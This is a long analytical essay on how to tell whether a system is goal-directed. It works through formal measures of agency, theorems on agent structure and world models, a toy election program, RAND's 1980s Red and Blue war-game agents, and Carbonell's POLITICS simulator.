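Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four balloons. Each goal on their list was to reach a particular balloon. The devices were tables that choose a move based on the last move and what is in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by nearly a thousand to one. They still favoured an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The method classified running in circles and turning at walls as the behaviour of a device. It also classified 100 random moves that way, with a probability of 92%.

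These verdicts match what most people would say, but they again depend partly on what was on the lists. Avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the wall-follower could not be classified as an agent that avoids walls. Orseau and colleagues propose a general version that would consider every computable device and weight each by the length of its shortest description. But in that version a device can include an agent's search procedure, so fixed-model search could appear on both lists.

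### Better than guessing

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, perhaps clumsily, than by treating every option as equally likely. They call this measure, which doesn't rely on a list of devices, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they build a predictor for each level of competence. Among all the decision rules that would achieve a given average score on the goal, the predictor is the most random one, because anything less random would assume more about the system than its competence. For a single choice, this gives a noisy maximiser. If V(a, r) is the number of votes that platform a wins against a rival at r, the noisy maximiser chooses a with probability

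p(a | r) = exp(β · V(a, r)) / Σ_b exp(β · V(b, r)),

where the sum runs over all eleven platforms b. The number β sets how reliably it picks good platforms. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it settles on the best response.

The score of a decision rule π for a goal U is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( ln p(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

D stands for a decision, Pa_D for what the system observes before making it, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. E_π is the average over the situations that arise and the choices the system makes in them, and "max" means the observer uses whichever predictor does best. The toy election has one decision with eleven options, so the score is the average of ln p(choice | rival) + ln 11. Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

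Against a rival at 7, the program chooses 6. The predictor does better and better as β rises:

| β | Probability the predictor gives to 6 | Improvement on guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 2.31 |
| no limit | 1 | 2.40 |

The score is therefore ln 11, or about 2.40 nats, the highest possible for a choice among eleven options. It is the same against every other rival platform, because each has exactly one best response and the program always picks it. A program that chooses at random scores 0, since no value of β predicts its choices better than uniform guessing. MacDermott and colleagues give an intermediate example, a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.19, while a mouse that always heads for the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69.

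All four versions of the program get the full 2.40 nats. MEG depends only on what a system chooses in each situation, so a search and a table with the same answers get the same score.

MEG avoids one difficulty with the causal test, which detects no decision in polling search once a modeller lists the poll replies among the program's inputs. MEG has no separate category of mechanisms, and polling search scores 2.40 whether or not the replies are listed. A system also scores 0 for anything it can't affect. If a coin toss decides who takes office, every program scores 0 for the goal of taking office, however well it does with the voters.

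If voters are contrary and back the farther party, platform 6 wins fewer votes than any other when the rival is at 7. Fixed-model search, the table and the short rule all choose it anyway, and all three still score 2.40 for the goal of winning votes. They do so because β can be negative, which makes the predictor pick the worst option and so predict these programs perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that doing as badly as possible is as unlikely to be an accident as doing as well as possible, and they suggest a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. With that change, the three programs score −2.40 and polling search, which moves to 10, scores +2.40.

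A better experiment mixes the two kinds of voters. The rival stays at 7, and a coin toss before each election decides whether the voters are ordinary or contrary. A platform's votes from ordinary voters and its votes from contrary voters always add up to eleven, so every platform averages 5.5 votes for a program that can't tell which kind it faces. A constant choice of 6 is therefore no evidence of wanting votes, and the three programs that make it score 0. Polling search chooses 6 or 10, whichever suits the voters, and scores 2.40. The 22-line table, which looks up one answer for each kind of voter, also scores 2.40. Varying the voters therefore distinguishes programs that respond to them from programs that don't, but it doesn't distinguish search from lookup.

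### Accidental success and the choice of goal

MEG is supposed to measure how unlikely it is that a system does well by accident, but how far it succeeds depends on the situations in which the system is observed. For example, suppose a party stands at 6 whatever its rival does. If the rival always stands at 7, the party always has the best platform and scores 2.40. If the rival is equally likely to stand at any of the eleven points, the party scores less than 0.4, even though nothing about it has changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a change in circumstances can alter the score, and that two almost identical decision rules can receive very different scores. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

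The score also depends on which goal the observer tests. Suppose the goal is to win the election by any margin. Platforms 4, 5 and 6 all beat a rival at 7, so the best available predictor gives each of them a probability of 1/3. The score against that rival drops to ln(11/3), or 1.30 nats. Averaged over all eleven rival platforms, and counting a tie as half a win, it is 1.15 nats. The program is as successful as before, but winning is easier than winning by the largest possible margin, so success is weaker evidence that the program was pursuing the goal.

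MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulated world where the player has to reach a target square without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the target from one square to four and measured an optimal player at each size. The score for the actual goal fell by half, from 37.8 to 18.9. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the moves, the score for that goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The player always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the actual goal did. For the eleven-voter program too, the goal with the highest score may not be the one its programmer set.

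Several goals can tie for the highest score. For example, the goal of staying as close as possible to the rival on the centre side also scores 2.40. If the observer allows goals about the two platforms themselves, even a table of random answers scores 2.40 for the goal of taking the positions listed in the table. MacDermott and colleagues give this as a reason to measure goals over outcomes such as votes and to leave out the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs.

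### A goal for every table

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, use a theorem to address how general this problem is. They represent a system only by its outward behaviour, using an object they call a transducer. A transducer produces an output, possibly at random, then takes an input and turns into another transducer, which does the same. Because this definition has no starting case, they use coinduction, a counterpart of mathematical induction for endless processes.

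The observer then describes an imaginary environment, which doesn't have to resemble the real one, and a success signal that the system can't see. If no other behaviour would be more likely to achieve success at least once in that environment, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is there and wanting that success. This is "as-if" agency, and the researchers take no position on whether a true agent needs anything more. When the table version faces contrary voters and stands at 6, an observer may say that it wants votes and believes that voters back the nearer party. The observer may say the same of fixed-model search, which really does store that assumption.

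The theorem states that a system is the unique best performer in some such environment if and only if its behaviour is deterministic (never random). For each deterministic system, the proof constructs an environment where the system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it does what it would have done anyway. After a single deviation, success becomes impossible for ever. This construction makes any of the 285 billion possible tables of eleven answers perfectly rational, including one that stands at 0 against everybody.

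There are usually many other permissible interpretations of the same system. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength because they consider the intentional stance optional. In their account, if an interpretation fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit after the next observation. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the system must also assume that it hasn't yet succeeded. A party that wants to win at least one of several elections, and never learns the results, should plan as if it has lost every one so far, because if it has already won one, its next platform makes no difference.

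Choosing at random can be rational when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether they have already passed an exit. Always leaving and never leaving both fail, so the best the driver can do is toss a fair coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. But a system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0 on MEG for every goal, so the driver would score 0 despite using the best available strategy.

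McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, because it suggests that agents have no special feature in their behaviour for an observer to detect. The theorem rules out the idea that a system is an agent if it is optimal for *some* goal. It is a weaker objection to Orseau and colleagues, who can give contrived goals very little weight, and to MacDermott and colleagues, who can restrict the outcomes that a goal may refer to. But both remedies bring back the observer's judgement, and the shift from 67% to 33% above shows how much can depend on it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, the plain-language companion to the coinductive paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) concede that their framework lacks what Dennett's reply needs, a way to say that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They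 suspect that the answer involves limited computing resources.

The other option is to examine the program's internals. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a neural network might eventually reveal its goals more reliably than its behaviour does, but they consider that research too young to rely on. Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour is a poor guide in any case, since the best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck. They hold that a system can be an agent only if its earlier activity changes how it processes information. None of the four versions meets this condition, because their code never changes. So examining a program's internals doesn't automatically separate search from lookup either, and an investigator who cares about that difference has to check whether the program compares options.

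## The RAND Red and Blue Agents, which retrieve stored reactions

In the early 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built two programs that each played a superpower in a war game. Checking whether they compared options takes more work than checking the eleven-voter program, whose code would fit on a page. But RAND's reports describe them in enough detail to show how they chose their moves.

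The programs belonged to RAND's Strategy Assessment Center, which worked for the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment and the Defense Nuclear Agency. Traditional war games put a team of people on each side. The Center wanted games that analysts could rerun from any point with one thing changed, so it replaced the teams with a "Red Agent" for the Soviet Union and a "Blue Agent" for the United States. In January 1981 it demonstrated the first version, Mark I, which automated only Red. Mark II, which it used in exercises in 1982, automated both sides.

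*The Mark II Red and Blue Agent Control Systems* (Jones, LaCasse and LaCasse, 1983) uses "agent" to mean a major player in a war game. In this loose sense, the eleven voters are agents too. The paper describes the software as a device that "by itself, knows nothing about strategy or national behaviors". Red and Blue run the same control program, and everything that makes one Soviet and the other American is in the data that people wrote for it.

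### One turn of the game

Suppose Soviet forces invaded Iran 17 days ago and have now met American forces in the Zagros mountains. It is Red's turn. The Scenario Agent, a program that plays all the other countries, fills in a table with the alignment and military involvement of 57 countries and factions. The Force Agent, which tracks military forces and works out the results of battles, fills in four more tables with some human help. These tables cover the war at sea, the war on land and in the air, the weapons in use against each kind of target, and the long-range nuclear forces.

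The Red program compares these five tables with the situations in its database and displays the closest ones, each with a set of instructions. An operator reads the instructions for the best match and carries them out. In this case they start with three questions:

- Has the United States begun sending more than one division of reinforcements to Europe?
- Has it attacked Soviet naval forces outside the Indian Ocean?
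- Does a forecast from the Force Agent show the invasion missing its deadlines, which fall on days 35 and 60?

If any answer is yes, Red mobilises the Warsaw Pact so that it can carry out a prepared war plan in Europe 15 days later. It also bombs air bases throughout Turkey if the Americans are using Turkish bases to attack Soviet forces in Iran. If all three answers are no, Red continues its campaign in Iran and sends Turkey only a threatening message.

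The operator reports the move to the Systems Monitor, which keeps the schedule and the record. The clock advances by two days if Red has mobilised and by five if it hasn't. The Force Agent calculates the results of the fighting, the Scenario Agent updates the other countries, and Blue receives the new tables before its move.

The stored situation for these instructions doesn't involve Turkey. Their writer added the Turkish branches because this entry might be the closest match in a game where Turkey was involved. Much of what looks like flexibility in Mark II comes from writers who planned for such cases.

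### Finding the closest situation

The five tables contain 780 descriptors, such as whether Turkey firmly supports Blue or whether Soviet missile submarines are on alert. Each descriptor has a short list of possible values. Even if each had only two, there would be more than 10^234 possible situations, too many for anyone to write instructions for them all.

Mark II first looks for an exact match. If there is none, it counts the descriptors on which each stored situation differs from the current one and displays the four situations with the fewest differences. Situations with fighting in the same places come first. Otherwise every descriptor counts equally, so whether America has launched its land-based nuclear missiles matters no more than whether Canada has called up its reserves.

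Mark I stored several hundred situations, using 15 descriptors. Each descriptor had between 5 and 30 possible values, so at least 30 billion situations were possible. Mark I gave the descriptors different weights, and Jones and colleagues say that this procedure worked very well for situations described in broad categories. They later added optional weights to Mark II, but had used them only experimentally when they wrote.

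This method goes further than the table version of the eleven-voter program because it gives an answer for situations that nobody wrote down. That answer can be a bad one, even in the toy election. Suppose the table has lines only for rivals at 0, 5 and 10, and the program uses the nearest one. Against a rival at 7, it uses the line for 5, stands at 5 and wins 6.5 votes, half a vote less than the best response. Against a rival at 8, it uses the line for 10, stands at 9 and wins 2 votes when it could have won 8. Similar situations sometimes need different reactions, and measuring similarity alone doesn't show when.

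In the war game, people were supposed to catch such mistakes. If no stored situation was close enough, staff wrote new instructions during the exercise and added them to the database. An instruction could also refer a question to the Analyst of Record, the person in charge of the game. Jones and colleagues admit that the two agents "frequently require considerable human intervention".

### Ivans, Sams and looking ahead

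Nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in such a war, so the Center wrote two versions of them. Ivan 1 is somewhat adventurous and contemptuous of Blue. Ivan 2 is more cautious, and the Center considered him more likely. There are also two American leaderships, Sam 1 and Sam 2. Jones and colleagues describe Sam 1 as the bolder one in their summary, but Sam 2 in a later chapter. Each Ivan or Sam is a separate database, so the same situation can lead to different instructions.

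The instructions often call for a "look-ahead", a forecast of what would happen if Red took a certain action. The Force Agent projects the fighting, and the Scenario Agent projects the reactions of other countries. If the forecast must also include Blue's response, the human operator of the Blue program briefly stops playing Blue and runs the program on a special database that reflects this particular Ivan's assumptions about Blue.

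The forecast can therefore be wrong. Ivan 1 may invade on the assumption that he faces a hesitant Sam and that America's allies will hold back, only to meet a much stronger response. Jones and colleagues wanted the program to make such mistakes, which they considered fundamental to understanding real conflicts.

In their longest example, Ivan 1 uses look-ahead to decide whether to intervene in Iran, where a pro-Soviet government is about to fall. It first projects how a war in Europe would go if the crisis spread. If Red would reach France in less than 30 days, plans A, B and C are all available. A slower advance rules out C, and a still slower one also rules out B. If Blue could hold near the West German border, Red stays out of Iran.

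If any plan remains, a second look-ahead forecasts an invasion of Iran with Sam 2 as the opponent. The choice then depends mainly on how many American troops would be there on day 11, measured in armoured-division equivalents.

| American forces in the forecast | Other conditions | Red's move |
|---|---|---|
| less than 0.4 | no significant Iranian resistance, and Red holds northern Iran by day 8 | plan C |
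| 0.4 to 1.2 | Red holds northern Iran by day 8, and Turkey stays out | plan B |
| 1.2 to 2 | Red holds northern Iran before day 14 and loses no more than 5 | plan A |
| more than 2 | none | no intervention |

The second look-ahead forecasts only one invasion, a version of plan B, and the program applies thresholds to that forecast to choose among the three plans and doing nothing. It never forecasts plans A and C or scores the plans against each other, so it isn't comparing options, although the process looks similar because it involves several plans, a forecast and a choice. If something changed so that plan C would fail while plan B still worked, the program could go on choosing C.

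Jones and colleagues call Mark II "major progress" towards realistic "chess-playing" automatons. But a typical chess program tries out many moves on an internal board before it picks one, and in Mark II the people who wrote the instructions had already done most of that work. For the Iranian crisis, they considered four courses of action, from doing nothing to using the crisis to gain even greater control in the region, and asked which suited Ivan 1's character.

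### The agent structure problem

An observer who saw only Red's moves might not notice that it retrieves stored reactions. Red threatens, mobilises and holds back at moments that make sense for a power with ambitions in the Persian Gulf, so the observer could naturally infer that it weighs the consequences internally. The agent structure problem is whether we can infer from a system's agent-like behaviour that it also has the internal parts of an agent.

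Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, conjectured in 2019 that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in one of three places: the program, its causal history, or the process that brought it to somebody's attention. He worded the conjecture to allow for a known counterexample, a giant table that lists the right action for every observation. He included the third place because a program could print every possible table, and someone would then have to find the excellent ones.

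The eleven-line table fits this conjecture. Only one of the 285 billion possible tables contains the best response to every rival, so a correct table almost certainly didn't arise by chance. Somebody counted votes, found the short rule, or copied the answers from someone who had. Mark II fits too, because its writers worked through the options before they wrote the instructions. But if the agent can be anywhere in a program's past, finding that agent tells us little about the program itself. Inherited agency raised the same difficulty for the causal test.

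John Wentworth's 2022 version is about the system itself, specifically one that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states. As such systems get larger or better at steering, the probability that they contain a world model and a search process should approach 1. A search process in his sense is a largely self-contained part that receives a problem or goal and returns a plan. Trying every option in turn, which he calls brute force, is not the kind of search he is interested in. He also gives no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it had a world model and a search process.

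By that standard, even fixed-model search is a weak example, since it just tries eleven platforms. Mark II has no part that receives a goal and returns a plan. Its look-ahead only forecasts the results of a plan it is given, as a world model does.

Wentworth's requirement that the parts be separate is open to question. A program can improve its plan a little, sample a few guesses about the world, check the plan against them and repeat, without ever storing an overall model of the world. It may well arrive at the same plan as a program with a separate model and search. Separate parts could still be the most efficient arrangement, but that would need its own proof.

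In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) outlines a possible theorem. Agent structure again has three parts: a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. Altair imagines running each program in a large class of possible programs in every environment in some large class, discarding the programs that do badly, and asking whether the remaining ones have agent structure.

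Some programs that perform well won't have agent structure, because any such program has a lookup-table version that performs exactly as well. Altair therefore also discards programs with descriptions that are too long. Altair hopes for a theorem that would guarantee a minimum amount of agent structure in the remaining programs. This minimum would rise as the programs run for longer, as the required performance increases and as the permitted length decreases. Most of the terms are still undefined, and Altair says that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof.

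The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a program that keeps to the left wall would solve them all, even though it has little or no agent structure. The short-rule version is similar to that program. In the toy election, one step towards the centre is always right as long as voters are spread evenly and back the nearer party.

### How large a table has to be

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the argument about length into a formula. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* defines a lookup table as a program that stores some representation of every input and every output and searches through them for an answer. The entries may be in code, with short codes for the most frequent ones. If the table has N entries in total, counting inputs and outputs, and the i-th distinct entry appears f_i times, then even the best code needs at least

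L = Σ_i f_i · log₂(N / f_i)

bits. A program that calculates the answers stays the same length however many inputs somebody tests it on, but L keeps growing. So if a program gives the right answers to so many inputs that L is greater than the program's own length, it can't be a lookup table.

N is 22 for the eleven-line table, which contains eleven rival platforms and eleven answers. The numbers 0 and 10 appear once each, 5 appears four times, and the other eight numbers appear twice each. The formula gives about 74 bits, or roughly nine characters of ordinary text. The 38 bits mentioned earlier covered only the answers. All four versions would be longer than 74 bits in a normal programming language, so the test can't show that any of them isn't a table.

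A limit on program length puts fixed-model search at a disadvantage here, because its list of voters and counting loop take more space than a table of eleven answers. A strict enough limit would exclude the search and keep the table, or keep only the short rule. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* acknowledges that a table may be the shorter program when there are few inputs.

In the discussion below that post, its author also grants that a table differs little from a calculation if the table covers every possible input. The eleven-line table covers every rival platform, but which inputs are possible depends on what can vary. The contrary voters of the causal test weren't on the list of inputs, and they immediately separated polling search from the table. Altair's other way to rule out tables is to require good performance in more environments than the table has lines for, and that works even in the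 toy election.

When voters can stand anywhere, a program's length becomes strong evidence about how it works. The table covering every arrangement of the voters has 3.9 million lines and, by the formula, takes up more than 90 million bits, or over 11 megabytes. Polling search handles the same cases with a poll and a short loop. A program of a few kilobytes that passed tests on all these arrangements would have to exploit some regularity in how voters produce votes.

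The argument rules out a complete table of reactions in Mark II, since no computer could hold one, but it doesn't show that the program searches. Mark II stores a limited number of entries and treats similar situations alike, which is a third possibility besides storing everything and working out consequences. We also don't know that its reactions were good. The writers had to make Ivan's behaviour agree with what scholars thought of Soviet leaders, and Jones and colleagues don't report any test of whether different moves would have served Red better. Because the argument starts from robust success, it needs evidence that Mark II's reactions succeeded.

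### When an agent must have a world model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind go further than the arguments about length by showing that agents of certain kinds must have a model of their world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision to maximize its expected score. Other people then change the environment in many ways, and the agent learns of each change and picks a new decision rule. If it always scores close to the best possible, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and a perfect agent's choices reveal the true model.

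The proof works by mixing two changes and finding the point at which the agent switches. Suppose the rival is at 7 and a perfect player knows only that the voters are ordinary with probability q and contrary otherwise. Platform 6 wins 7q + 4(1 − q) votes on average, and platform 10 wins 2q + 9(1 − q). As the outsider raises q from 0 to 1, the player switches from 10 to 6 at q = ½, because platform 6 is 5 votes better than platform 10 with ordinary voters and 5 votes worse with contrary ones. If the second gap had been three times the first, the player would have switched at ¾. An outsider who has never seen a voter can therefore learn the relative size of the two gaps from the switch, and can work out the whole model from enough such switches.

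The theorem requires the agent to cope with every mixture of a large set of changes to all the variables that affect its score. It holds for almost all environments, with exceptions for finely tuned ones. It also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment variables that determine the score. The toy election can meet this last condition if we treat the voters' positions and habits as the environment and the vote count as the score, but a war game can't, because an invasion changes nearly everything that matters afterwards. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the same result without this restriction.

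Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules stay fixed. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or else a third. The number of steps in the longest such sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine the probability P of each possible change of state, with an error of at most

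√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and a change that happens half the time, the bound is 0.71 at depth 2, which is nearly useless, and 0.1 at depth 51. The proof again relies on finding switches. The agent chooses between two goals, and its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve.

A second theorem in the same paper is more relevant to the eleven-voter program. If an agent's next action immediately decides whether it achieves each of its goals, even perfect choices give no useful bound on these probabilities. The four versions make one choice and get their votes at once, so their success against eleven rivals is no reason to expect them to have a world model. This is consistent with the table and the short rule, which have none.

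Mark II doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. Nobody showed that it did nearly as well as possible after a wide range of changes, and it has no way to receive an arbitrary goal. An operator can swap one Ivan for another, but can't give Ivan 1 the goal of securing the Turkish coast and then withdrawing unless somebody writes the instructions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment, as commanders in a war do. That would remove one obstacle to applying the 2025 result to war games, but evidence about Mark II's performance would still be lacking.

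Even where the theorems apply, they don't establish agent structure in Wentworth's sense. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's decision rule contains all the information in a world model and that an algorithm can extract it, but not that the agent has a separate part that holds the model or that it uses one to compare actions. A gigantic table with a nearly perfect answer for every goal and history would also satisfy the 2025 theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that one can view even a decision rule as implicitly containing one. We would also need something like the limit on length to infer agent structure from these theorems.

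### Mark II with and without look-ahead

Neither length nor the theorems settle the matter for Mark II, so we have to go by its documentation. Without look-ahead, Mark II has none of Altair's three parts. It describes the current situation but can't predict what an action would lead to. It doesn't generate candidate actions, and Ivan's values exist only as somebody's reasons for writing one instruction rather than another. Mark II retrieves a reaction, as the table version does, but also has a rule for near misses.

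With look-ahead, the Red Agent has a world model. The Force and Scenario Agents predict the results of a plan, and the special Blue database predicts the opponent's reply. If the Center's staff change the Force Agent so that American troops reach the Gulf in half the time, the forecast for the Iranian crisis will show more American troops on day 11, and Red may drop from plan C to plan B even though nobody has changed its instructions. Without look-ahead, Red would retrieve the same reaction as before.

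Mark II has one advantage over fixed-model search, whose stored voters can drift away from the real ones. Mark II's forecasts use the same Force and Scenario models as the game, so a change in how fast troops move reaches the forecast automatically. But if the staff change Blue's character by replacing a hesitant Sam with a bold one, Ivan 1 still uses its own picture of Blue and makes the same choice. By the causal test, Red adapts to changes in how troops move and fight, at least where the instructions call for a forecast, but not to changes in its opponent.

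The program represents Ivan 1's values only in part. Its thresholds record how much resistance Ivan 1 will accept, but they don't rank outcomes in a way the program could apply to a new case, and it has no explicit tree of goals like the one in POLITICS. The planning module is still missing, because people chose which plan to forecast and what to do with the result. So Mark II with look-ahead uses a model of the world, but it doesn't meet the deliberative definition, which requires an agent to evaluate alternative actions and take the best.

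The Center knew about this limitation. In *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Steeb and Gillogly (1983) expected rules that match the current situation without modelling the opponent's response to "fare poorly". In their design for Mark III, military experts would write scripts, which are branching sequences of timed actions with goals to reach by certain dates. The program would forecast a script's result and, if the result missed a goal, search for changes to the script that would achieve it.

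In their example, Red considers a worldwide nuclear strike on military targets to keep Blue from retaliating effectively against Soviet ones. The forecast shows Blue launching its missiles while the attack is still on its way, so Red adds a step that blinds the American early-warning systems. The program keeps its goal fixed and searches for a plan that meets it, which Mark II does not do. The design would have come close to agent structure, although experts would still have supplied the scripts.

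The prototypes the Center had built by 1986 were more limited. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how they follow a large number of rules to assess the situation, set objectives and choose a war plan. The program then tests the plan with a look-ahead and either carries it out or reconsiders. Davis and colleagues fixed the order of reasoning in advance and didn't rely on general search techniques. Their list of future improvements includes using look-aheads to compare plans explicitly, as fixed-model search does with eleven platforms.

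## POLITICS, and whose goals a simulator pursues

RAND's Mark II couldn't apply Ivan 1's values to a case its writers hadn't foreseen, because those values existed only as the writers' reasons for choosing one instruction over another. POLITICS, which Jaime Carbonell had built a few years earlier, stored its values as data. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) explains how the program took in a short news item about international affairs, interpreted it as an American conservative or liberal would, and answered questions about what the United States should do.

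An ideology in POLITICS is mostly a set of goal trees, one for each country or other actor. A goal tree ranks an actor's goals by importance and shows which goals serve other goals. In the conservative set, the main Soviet goal is world domination, and the main American goal is to contain communism. A strong defence is a means to containment. In the liberal set, both countries want world peace above all, and humanitarian goals matter more than a strong defence.

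### From a news item to a recommendation

In Carbonell's main example, the operator asks for a conservative interpretation and types that Congress will probably approve the Panama Canal treaty. POLITICS converts the sentence into a structured description and looks for a matching script, which is a stored outline of how a familiar kind of event unfolds. It finds the script for parliamentary procedure and fills in that Congress votes, the issue is the treaty, and the result is a yes. The script also includes what the sentence leaves out, that approval means a vote in favour and that an approved treaty's provisions take effect. The key provisions, which POLITICS has in memory, move the Canal Zone from American to Panamanian control.

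The program then checks this outcome against the goal trees. It reports that the outcome would damage two American goals, because military strength would fall and the United States would be less able to deter Soviet aggression. It also reports that the change would activate a Russian goal, control of Panama.

The operator can now ask POLITICS whether the United States should approve the treaty. It answers no, because the treaty is bad for the country. Asked further questions, it adds that the United States would lose the canal and that Russia would try to take it over because of its military value. It predicts that Panama's leader, Torrijos, would let that happen, because it classifies him as a communist. When the operator finally asks what the United States should do to stop Russia, POLITICS answers that Congress should vote against the treaty.

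POLITICS works only with relative likelihood, in the sense that one actor's plan can make an outcome more or less probable, and assigns no probabilities. According to Carbonell, it evaluates a possible decision by two standards, which are how the decision would affect the actor's goals and how likely it is to succeed, including whether an opponent could block it. In the Panama example, approving the treaty does badly on the first standard because it damages two important goals. The second makes the Russian takeover a serious threat, since the United States might be unable to stop it once the canal belonged to Panama.

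### About forty strategies

The recommendations come from rules that Carbonell calls counterplanning strategies. Counterplanning is planning against someone with their own plans, either to stop them or to get past their attempts to stop you. Carbonell found that about forty strategies were enough for most situations and conflicts between goals.

Each strategy begins with a trigger, a set of quick tests that the program can apply directly to the situation. If the situation passes, the program checks further conditions, which may take a lot of inference and may invoke other strategies. If these hold too, the strategy supplies one or more recommended actions, sometimes with subrules that add detail. The triggers usually leave only three or four strategies to examine.

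The strategy "threaten higher level goal" applies when two actors, X and Y, have goals that exclude each other. X looks for something that Y values more than the disputed goal and that X could block. If X finds one, X should try to block it and can expect Y to give up the disputed goal to protect it. Under a subrule, X should choose a target that Y can't defend while still pursuing the disputed goal, or one that Y can have only if X relents, which gives X a bargaining position.

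Carbonell's example is the oil embargo that Arab countries imposed on the United States after it supported Israel in the 1973 war. The Arab countries wanted to end American aid to Israel, so they threatened the American oil supply, which mattered more to the United States and which it could not directly restore. In the "trick option", one side only pretends to make the threat. This fails more often because the other side may find out.

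To use this strategy, X has to know how Y ranks its goals, and POLITICS gets this ranking from Y's goal tree. Carbonell illustrates a related step with a prison guard who doesn't know how a prisoner plans to escape. The guard asks himself what he would do in the prisoner's place and then blocks that plan. All four versions of the eleven-voter program respond to the rival's position, but none of them uses information about the rival's goals. POLITICS does, although that information comes from a description of the rival that somebody wrote beforehand.

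POLITICS does not compare options when it explains something that has already happened. For the embargo, it records that the two sides' goals conflict, waits for the next event, and searches for a strategy that would have called for it. Carbonell considers this a better model of human thought than listing everything the Arab countries might have done and then checking which of these they did, and one that takes less computation. Few people foresaw the embargo, but once it came, almost everyone understood the reasons for it.

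When POLITICS has to predict or advise, it must run its strategies forwards, and some of them do require a comparison. Suppose X's plan needs somebody's cooperation and Y is preventing it. The relevant strategy lists three alternatives: get the cooperation in a way that Y can't affect, switch to a plan that doesn't need it, or make Y stop. X should choose the alternative with the smallest drawbacks, judged by which of X's other goals it would damage, how high those goals are in the tree, and what resources it would use up. If the guard can hold the prisoner only by pointing a gun at him for his entire sentence, the guard may decide that it is better to let him go.

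This is option comparison, with a goal tree in place of a vote count. It goes further than Mark II, which forecast one invasion and applied thresholds to the result. But POLITICS compares only the few alternatives that a strategy lists, whereas fixed-model search scores every platform. Carbonell also concedes that cost is hard to define precisely. The Panama example doesn't show such a comparison. POLITICS recommends rejecting the treaty, and the printed run doesn't show it evaluating any other way to keep Russia out, such as approving the treaty with military guarantees.

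### Changing the ideology

Carbonell could replace the conservative goal trees with the liberal ones without changing the strategies. He prints a liberal interpretation of a story in which Congress has voted to fund the Trident submarine, but not of the Panama story. POLITICS predicts that Russia will probably build more submarines. When the operator asks what the United States should do in that case, the program recommends negotiating with Russia to stop the arms race.

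This advice comes from a strategy called "mutual goal abandonment", which applies when two actors have incompatible goals and continuing to compete could damage something both value more. Under the liberal trees, the United States and the Soviet Union each want military superiority but rank peace above it, so they should agree to give up the race.

The same strategy shouldn't apply with the conservative trees. In those trees, the Soviet Union's main goal is world domination, and an arms race doesn't damage any Soviet goal ranked above world domination. The program would have to recommend something else, even though it has the same forty strategies.

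An ideology in POLITICS contains beliefs as well as goals, since the Soviet tree is a belief about what the Soviet Union wants. A policy maker with the liberal's American tree and the conservative's Soviet one would want peace above all but think that the Soviet Union wants to rule the world. The negotiating strategy would fail here too, for the same reason as before. So in the submarine story, changing the belief is enough to change the advice, even when the American goals stay the same.

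The eleven-voter example allows the same separation. When the goal is to win the most votes against a rival at 7, fixed-model search chooses 6. If the programmer changes the goal to "stand as far left as possible while still winning", the same loop chooses 4, which wins 6 votes to 5. If the programmer keeps the original goal but edits the file so that voters back the farther party, the loop chooses 10. Someone who saw only that the answer had changed couldn't tell which edit caused it.

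### The program, the policy maker, or both

At least three things in POLITICS might be called agents. The program without goal trees is the weakest candidate. It has scripts and strategies, but it can't find the least damaging plan, because that depends on which goals each plan damages. It is like fixed-model search that still has its voter data but has no instruction about what to maximise.

The conservative policy maker who seems to have goals is not a real person. The program depicts a type, much as a novelist might depict a general, and a convincing description of a decision maker does not itself make decisions. The depiction is also thin. Carbonell writes that the program's decisions further the goals of the United States as a conservative policy maker perceives them, so the goals are the country's. The examples include nothing that the policy maker wants personally, such as re-election.

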